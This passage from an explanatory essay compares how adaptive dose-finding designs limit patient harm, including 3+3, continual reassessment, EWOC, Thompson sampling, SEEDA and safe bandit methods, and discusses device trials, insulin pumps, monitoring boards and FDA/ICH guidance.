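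The evidence behind each dose increase is weak. If none of three patients has a toxicity, the true rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. If one of six does, it could be as high as 58%. These figures apply to the dose the patients have already taken. The rule does not estimate toxicity at the next dose, so the protection comes mostly from the investigators' choice of small steps between doses.

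*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviewed 256 cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022. Of those that escalated doses, 74% used the 3+3 rule, while the share of designs based on a statistical model had risen to only about 10%. Li and colleagues name a lack of time, money and statisticians as barriers, and say many practitioners see a model's decisions as a black box. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (October 2025) still describes rules such as 3+3 as the mainstream method. Designs that allow for late toxicities are even rarer. Yin and colleagues found only 141 published trials that had used one.

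About half of the dose-escalation trials in the review never reached a dose that was too toxic. A better safety rule would have changed little for the patients in those trials. But a counting rule also chooses poorly among tolerable doses, because it ignores benefit. *A Novel Method for Inserting Dose Levels Mid‐Trial in Early‐Phase Oncology Combination* cites this kind of weakness and Project Optimus, an initiative of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Oncology Center of Excellence, as reasons to look for better designs.

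### Continual reassessment and overdose control

*Continual reassessment method* (1990) introduced the leukaemia trial's design, which picks the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, call this a greedy strategy because it always acts on the best current estimate. The design treats a dose 5 points above the target as no worse than one 5 points below, and it ignores how uncertain the estimate is. That is why it recommended the twelvefold increase in the leukaemia trial.

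Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed escalation with overdose control (EWOC) to prevent such jumps. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose at which the probability of toxicity equals the target. Nobody knows it, so the design starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents the clinicians' beliefs, and revises it after each result. The next patient takes the highest dose $x$ for which

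$$P(\text{MTD} < x \mid \text{data so far}) \le \alpha .$$

The bound $\alpha$ is often 25%. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib that used this figure. A bound below 50% makes the design cautious because it weights an overdose more heavily than an equally likely underdose.

*Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* explains that Babb and colleagues suggested a prior in which every MTD in the dose range is equally likely. Doses in the leukaemia trial ran from 0.5 to 6 mg, so with that prior the highest dose with at most a 25% chance of exceeding the MTD is $0.5 + 0.25 \times 5.5 \approx 1.9$ mg. Suppose also that the clinicians' beliefs about the MTD were independent of their beliefs about toxicity at the lowest dose. The first three patients, who took 0.5 mg without a toxicity, would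 then have provided no information about the MTD, and the cap would have stayed at 1.9 mg. EWOC would have ruled out both the 6 mg that the continual reassessment method called for and the 3 mg that the investigators gave instead.

However, this result depends heavily on the prior. If the clinicians had thought the MTD could be as high as 12 mg, the cap would have been 3.4 mg with the same three patients, and EWOC would have allowed 3 mg, the dose at which one patient fell into a coma.

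### How the overdose bound compares with δ

EWOC applies its limit to each new patient, so it resembles a per-step limit, but it is much looser than the limits in bandit theory. According to *GUIP1*, a software package for dose-escalation trials, the expected share of patients who receive an overdose is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 25\%$, that allows up to 4.5 overdoses on average in a trial of 18 patients. LC-LUCB's $\delta$ covers the whole trial, so with $\delta = 5\%$ the chance of even one treatment above the limit is at most 5%. To get the same protection from EWOC by dividing the risk among 18 patients, the investigators would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.3%. In the example, lowering $\alpha$ from 25% to 5% would already give a cap of about 0.8 mg.

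Like the Bayesian limit in the previous section, EWOC's 25% limit is only as reliable as the prior. If the true MTD in the example is 1 mg, a dose of 1.9 mg is an overdose, whatever the clinicians believed beforehand.

EWOC also ignores the size of an overdose. A dose that raises the probability of toxicity from 33% to 35% counts the same as one that raises it to 80%. A patient may reasonably accept a 25% chance of the first but not of the second.

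Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2015), in *A toxicity-dependent feasibility bound for the escalation with overdose control approach*, address a problem with changing $\alpha$ during the trial. Investigators may start with a low $\alpha$ to avoid severe overdoses early on, then raise it as data accumulate so that dosing doesn't stay as cautious. This can lead to an incoherent decision, in which the dose rises right after a patient has had a toxicity. Suppose a toxicity at 1.9 mg lowers the highest plausible MTD from 6 to 5 mg, with all values still equally likely. If $\alpha$ stays at 25%, the next dose is 1.6 mg. If $\alpha$ rises to 35% at the same time, the next dose is 2.1 mg, which is higher than the dose that caused the toxicity.

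### Thompson sampling in simulated dose-finding trials

Aziz and colleagues tested whether a dose-finding trial benefits from some deliberate exploration. Their version of Thompson sampling chooses each dose with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). They simulated 2,000 trials for each of nine toxicity curves. Each trial had six doses, a toxicity target of 30%, and 36 patients treated in groups of three.

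Thompson sampling identified the maximum tolerated dose more often than the continual reassessment method in only three of the nine cases. It also exposed patients to risks that clinicians would not accept. When even the lowest dose had a toxicity rate of 30%, it gave 4.6% of patients, or between one and two per trial, the top dose, which had a toxicity rate of 80%.

Aziz and colleagues added two restricted versions of Thompson sampling. TS(ε) rejects a randomly chosen dose if its estimated toxicity differs by more than 5 percentage points from that of the dose the continual reassessment method would pick. After 50 rejections, it uses the least toxic of the rejected doses. TS_A never skips an untried dose, and it excludes any dose with more than an 80% chance of being more toxic than the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Each restricted version beat the continual reassessment method at finding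 the MTD in five of the nine cases.

The limit in TS_A is much looser than EWOC's 25%. It still reduced overdosing during the trial, but it sometimes led the trial to recommend the wrong dose. The table shows results for six doses with toxicity rates of 10, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75%, the third of which is the MTD.

| Design | Patients who took a dose above the MTD | Trials that recommended the MTD | Trials that recommended a higher dose |
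|---|---|---|---|
| Continual reassessment | 26% | 61% | 23% |
| Plain Thompson sampling | 29% | 59% | 20% |
| TS(ε) | 22% | 59% | 23% |
| TS_A | 16% | 52% | 33% |

With TS_A, about four fewer of the 36 patients took a dose above the maximum tolerated dose than with continual reassessment. But in a third of its trials, the dose recommended at the end was too toxic, probably because fewer patients had taken the higher doses and the estimates for those doses were less certain. The next trial would give that dose to more people, so a safety limit that covers only the patients in one trial can shift harm to the patients in the next.

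The same simulations include the 3+3 rule, which recommended the MTD in 31% of trials in this case. That result should be read with some caution because the simulated rule was evidently more permissive than the written one. In the case where the lowest dose had a toxicity rate of 30%, the rule as Aziz and colleagues describe it would stop at that dose in 51% of trials, but their simulated version stopped there in only 30%.

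Aziz and colleagues also prove a theorem about the simplest version of Thompson sampling, which treats the doses as unrelated. The expected number of patients who take any particular wrong dose grows only as the logarithm of the number of patients $n$. For a wrong dose with toxicity rate $p$ and an MTD whose rate $q$ exactly matches the target, the main term is

$$\frac{\log n}{p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}} .$$

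With $p = 0.45$, $q = 0.30$ and 36 patients, this is about 72, twice the number of patients. The theorem describes very long trials and is not useful for a phase I study. In the simulations, this version often did little better than choosing a dose at random.

The benefit of newer cancer drugs may stop rising above some dose while toxicity continues to rise. For these drugs, Aziz and colleagues look for the lowest dose with the greatest benefit among those whose toxicity is at most 35%. They compared their method, TS_A, with an earlier design, MTA-RA, in simulated trials of 60 patients. Both designs exclude a dose only when it has more than a 90% probability of exceeding the toxicity limit. TS_A gave a smaller share of patients doses above the limit in every case. In one case where only the lowest dose was within the limit, MTA-RA recommended the second-lowest dose in 33% of trials.

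Kojima found even less benefit from exploration. He added Thompson sampling to two designs that raise or lower the dose based on the share of patients who had toxicities at the current dose. For a target of 30%, one of them, the Bayesian optimal interval design, keeps the dose unchanged if that share is between 23.6% and 35.8%. In six simulated cases with 10,000 trials each, plain Thompson sampling never improved the chance of finding the MTD. When the MTD was the highest of six doses, the interval design found it in 49% of trials without Thompson sampling and 17% with it. After three patients, the probability distribution for a dose's toxicity is so wide that random draws from it are mostly noise. A greedy version that used the distribution's average instead did better than the original interval design in four of the six cases.

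### A limit on average toxicity

*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes SEEDA, an algorithm that learns about benefit and toxicity together. It tries to maximize the number of patients who benefit while keeping average toxicity over the trial within a limit $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This constraint is a cumulative harm budget, not a per-step limit, and the theorem allows the average to exceed $\theta$ by a small amount.

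Shen and colleagues write that SEEDA chooses from doses that satisfy the limit with high confidence, but the formula does something else. They model the toxicity of dose $k$ as $b_k^{\,a}$, where $b_k$ is a known number between 0 and 1 and $a$ is an unknown number that is the same for all doses. SEEDA admits a dose if

$$b_k^{\,\hat a + \alpha(t)} \le \theta ,$$

where $\hat a$ is the estimate and $\alpha(t)$ allows for its uncertainty. Because $b_k$ is below 1, adding to the exponent makes the toxicity look lower. Suppose $b_k = 0.5$, $\hat a = 1$ and $\alpha(t) = 0.6$. The best estimate of toxicity is 50%, but the formula gives 33%, so the dose passes a limit of 35%. SEEDA therefore chooses from what Sridharan and Yoo call the optimistic set, which contains every dose that might be safe. A per-step limit would require subtracting $\alpha(t)$ instead.

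The simulations confirm this. The main one had 900 patients, a toxicity limit of 35%, and six doses with toxicity rates of 1, 5, 15, 20, 45 and 60%. SEEDA gave the two highest doses, both above the limit, to about 17% of patients, or 155 people, yet average toxicity was 20%, well within the limit. SEEDA-Plateau, a version that assumes benefit levels off, gave these doses to 16%. It recommended the best dose in 87% of trials, compared with 47% for SEEDA, which could not distinguish that dose from the next one up because both had the same benefit.

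In the same simulation, the continual reassessment method gave 63% of patients one of the two highest doses. It did so because it favors the dose whose toxicity rate is closest to the target of 35%, not because it lacked data. A rate of 45% is 10 points from the target and a rate of 20% is 15 points away, so the method preferred the more toxic dose. A limit of 35% would have ruled out that dose and allowed the less toxic one.

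The paper's comparison with the 3+3 rule is unreliable. The paper lists the same percentages for the rule in three problems with different toxicity rates. In the main simulation, the rule reportedly recommended one of the two highest doses in 68% of trials. A trial must pass every dose up to the one with 45% toxicity to do this, and the rule's formula puts the probability of that at 13%.

SEEDA also begins by giving every dose once, including the most toxic. Shen and colleagues ran another test using a benefit curve fitted to data from a real study. The data contained no toxicity results, so they simulated these with the same formula that the algorithm assumes. Two of the five doses had toxicity rates of 60% and 80%. Out of 300 groups of three patients, SEEDA gave each of these doses to one group and hardly ever returned to them. Those six patients would be expected to have about four toxicities.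 The algorithm's bound on unsafe treatments does not grow with the length of the trial, which is reassuring over 900 patients. But in a trial the size of the leukaemia study, giving six doses to three patients each would use up all 18 patients before any learning took place.

### Finding the best of several drugs

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) comes closest to the per-step limits of bandit theory. Its trial compares several drugs, each at a range of doses, to find which works best at its highest safe dose. With probability at least $1-\delta$, expected harm must stay within the limit for every patient in the trial. The designers must know one safe dose of each drug at the start.

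When harm is assumed to be proportional to dose, the algorithm works in rounds. In each round it gives every remaining drug at its highest certified dose, estimates the harm per unit of dose, adds a margin for error and calculates a new certified dose. It drops a drug once that drug's highest plausible benefit is below another drug's lowest plausible benefit. The margin halves each round, so each round needs more than four times as many patients as the one before.

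Suppose a trial compares two drugs like the one in the dosing example, with a starting dose of 0.3, a harm limit of 0.3 and a true harm of 0.4 per unit. With $\delta = 0.05$, harm and benefit scores between 0 and 1, and estimates that equal the true values, the algorithm first raises the dose after 325 patients per drug, to 0.37, and reaches 0.53 after about 1,420. The algorithm keeps to a strict limit, but it needs far more patients than a phase I trial has.

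When harm rises with the dose in an unknown way, Wang and colleagues assume only a maximum steepness, as in SafeOpt. They then have to let the algorithm exceed the limit by a chosen amount. To show that a drug is inferior, the algorithm needs an upper bound on the drug's benefit at the highest safe dose, and a dose just above the limit provides one because benefit never falls as the dose rises. The algorithm therefore can't drop a drug until it has given some patients a dose at or above the limit.

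In simulations, this version needed about half as many tests as SafeOpt to find the best drug. Wang and colleagues report that no algorithm gave an unsafe dose, but for their own algorithm this can only mean that no dose broke the relaxed limit. The simulated drugs were also unrealistic. Toxicity at dose $a$ was $1/(1+e^{-a})$, which is 50% at a dose of zero, so with a limit of 30%, every safe dose was negative. Negative doses make sense only if $a$ stands for something like the logarithm of the dose. At the limit, the best drug helped about 50% of patients and the others helped fewer than one in 1,000, so the drugs were unusually easy to tell apart.

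| Design | Limit on harm | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | None on probability; stops after two toxicities at a dose | Groups of three to six patients |
| Continual reassessment | None; aims at a target from either side | Each dose choice |
| EWOC | Chance that the dose exceeds the MTD is at most $\alpha$, often 25% | Each patient, if the prior is right |
| TS_A | Chance that the dose is more toxic than the MTD is at most 80% | Each group of patients, if the prior is right |
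| SEEDA | Average toxicity near or below a limit, with probability $1-\delta$ | The whole trial |
| Wang and colleagues, linear version | Expected harm within a limit, with probability $1-\delta$ | Every patient |

The results for the last three designs come only from simulations. EWOC is the strictest design here that investigators have used on patients.

### Nerve stimulation and phone prompts

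Researchers have tested safe Bayesian optimization on patients receiving nerve stimulation. In 2018, Sui and colleagues reported clinical experiments in which StageOpt, a successor to SafeOpt, chose settings for spinal cord stimulation. StageOpt first expands the set of settings certified as safe, then looks for the best setting. The 2024 experiment described at the start also learned part of its safety rule from the patient's and therapists' scores.

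This is a good setting for such algorithms. Each stimulation lasts less than a second, the response is immediate, and the therapist can stop at once. One session can produce more data than a whole phase I trial. But experiments with so few people provide little evidence about rare harms. Even 100 independent stimulations without harm would be compatible with a risk of up to 3% per stimulation. Stimulations in the same person are not independent, and they reveal very little about the next patient, whose sensitivity may differ.

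HeartSteps and Oralytics have treated more people, with much less at stake. HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks. Its first trial enrolled 44 adults for six weeks and sent suggestions with fixed probabilities, so it did not learn online. A later version for people with high blood pressure used Thompson sampling to decide up to five times a day whether to send a suggestion. Under the most important safety rule, which the designers set and never changed, the app had to send nothing when the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving. The algorithm learned only the burden of frequent messages, which it estimated from how many a person had recently received.

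In the Oralytics trial, the designers kept the probability of a prompt between 20 and 80% at every decision so that the data would contain enough of both choices for later analysis. Because of the lower bound, the algorithm would still send about 28 prompts over 140 decisions even if there were overwhelming evidence that they only annoyed the participant. A per-step harm limit instead requires the probability of a treatment to fall to zero if its harm may be too high. Designers can combine the two by applying the lower bound only to treatments already certified as safe.

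### Adaptive insulin dosing

The iLet insulin pump is the clearest case of a learner that can seriously harm patients. The Bionic Pancreas Research Group reported the pump's main trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. For 13 weeks, 219 people with type 1 diabetes used the pump and 107 continued their usual care. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose over the preceding months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the pump group and stayed at 7.7% in the usual-care group.

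Severe hypoglycemia occurred at a rate of 17.7 events per 100 person-years with the pump and 10.8 with usual care, or about ten events in the pump group and three in the smaller usual-care group over 13 weeks. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.39), but the trial can't rule out that the pump increases the risk substantially. With so few events, even a randomized trial of 326 people could not have verified a strict limit on severe hypoglycemia.

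The pump adapts within limits its designers built in, and it cannot deliver a test dose just to gather data. Its safety therefore depends more on tested engineering and on alarms that prompt the patient to act than on a statistical guarantee.

### Stopping rules and monitoring boards

Trials usually add a stopping rule to the rule that picks doses. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology* gives the example of ending an EWOC trial after three toxicities in a row, which means the rule can't act until three patients have been harmed. With 18 patients, it ends the trial 75% of the time when the doses have a toxicity rate of 50%, but also 28% of the time when the rate is an acceptable 30%.

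The rule described earlier excludes a dose only once it is more than 95% likely to be too toxic, so a dose with a 90% chance of being too toxic stays in the trial. A certified safe set instead excludes a dose until the data show that it is safe. Stopping rules can therefore complement a per-step limit but cannot replace one.

People also make some of the decisions. In the leukaemia trial, for example, the investigators overruled the model. Larger trials often have a data monitoring board of independent experts who review the results during the trial and can recommend changing or stopping it. Unlike any algorithm in this field, a board can notice harms that nobody included in the harm signal.

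But a board cannot approve every decision a fast learner makes. At full participation, the Oralytics algorithm made about 11,000 decisions, and an insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 a day for each patient. The board has to review the decision rule and its results instead. It could also approve updates beforehand if they are as infrequent as the weekly ones in Oralytics.

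### What regulators ask for

The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials of drugs and biological products allows changes during a trial if the investigators planned them in advance. An online learning policy can meet this condition because its designers can specify the updating rule before the first patient arrives, even though nobody knows which doses it will choose. The guidance mostly addresses false conclusions, biased estimates and trial integrity. The designers must show, often by simulation, how likely the trial is to conclude that an ineffective drug works.

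The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules across countries, released a draft guideline on adaptive trials, E20, for public comment in June 2025. The draft focuses on confirmatory trials, the large late studies on which approval depends, and has similar principles. Neither document sets a maximum probability of harm for each treatment decision. Sponsors must justify the risk to participants case by case, and ethics committees review it separately.

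Regulators may reject a design even if it formally limits overdoses. In one case, the FDA rejected a proposal to use EWOC and required a rule-based design with accelerated dose increases. Rules that clinicians can check by hand have an advantage in discussions with regulators, even when a model would use the data better.

For medical devices, the main question is whether the product changes after approval. A US law passed in 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for devices with AI software. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

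A pump like the iLet can adapt its doses to one patient without such a plan, because the FDA reviewed the method of adaptation as part of the product. If a pump instead pooled data from all its users and revised its dosing method for everyone, the manufacturer would have to define the permitted revisions and the tests for them beforehand. A per-step limit could be one of those tests.
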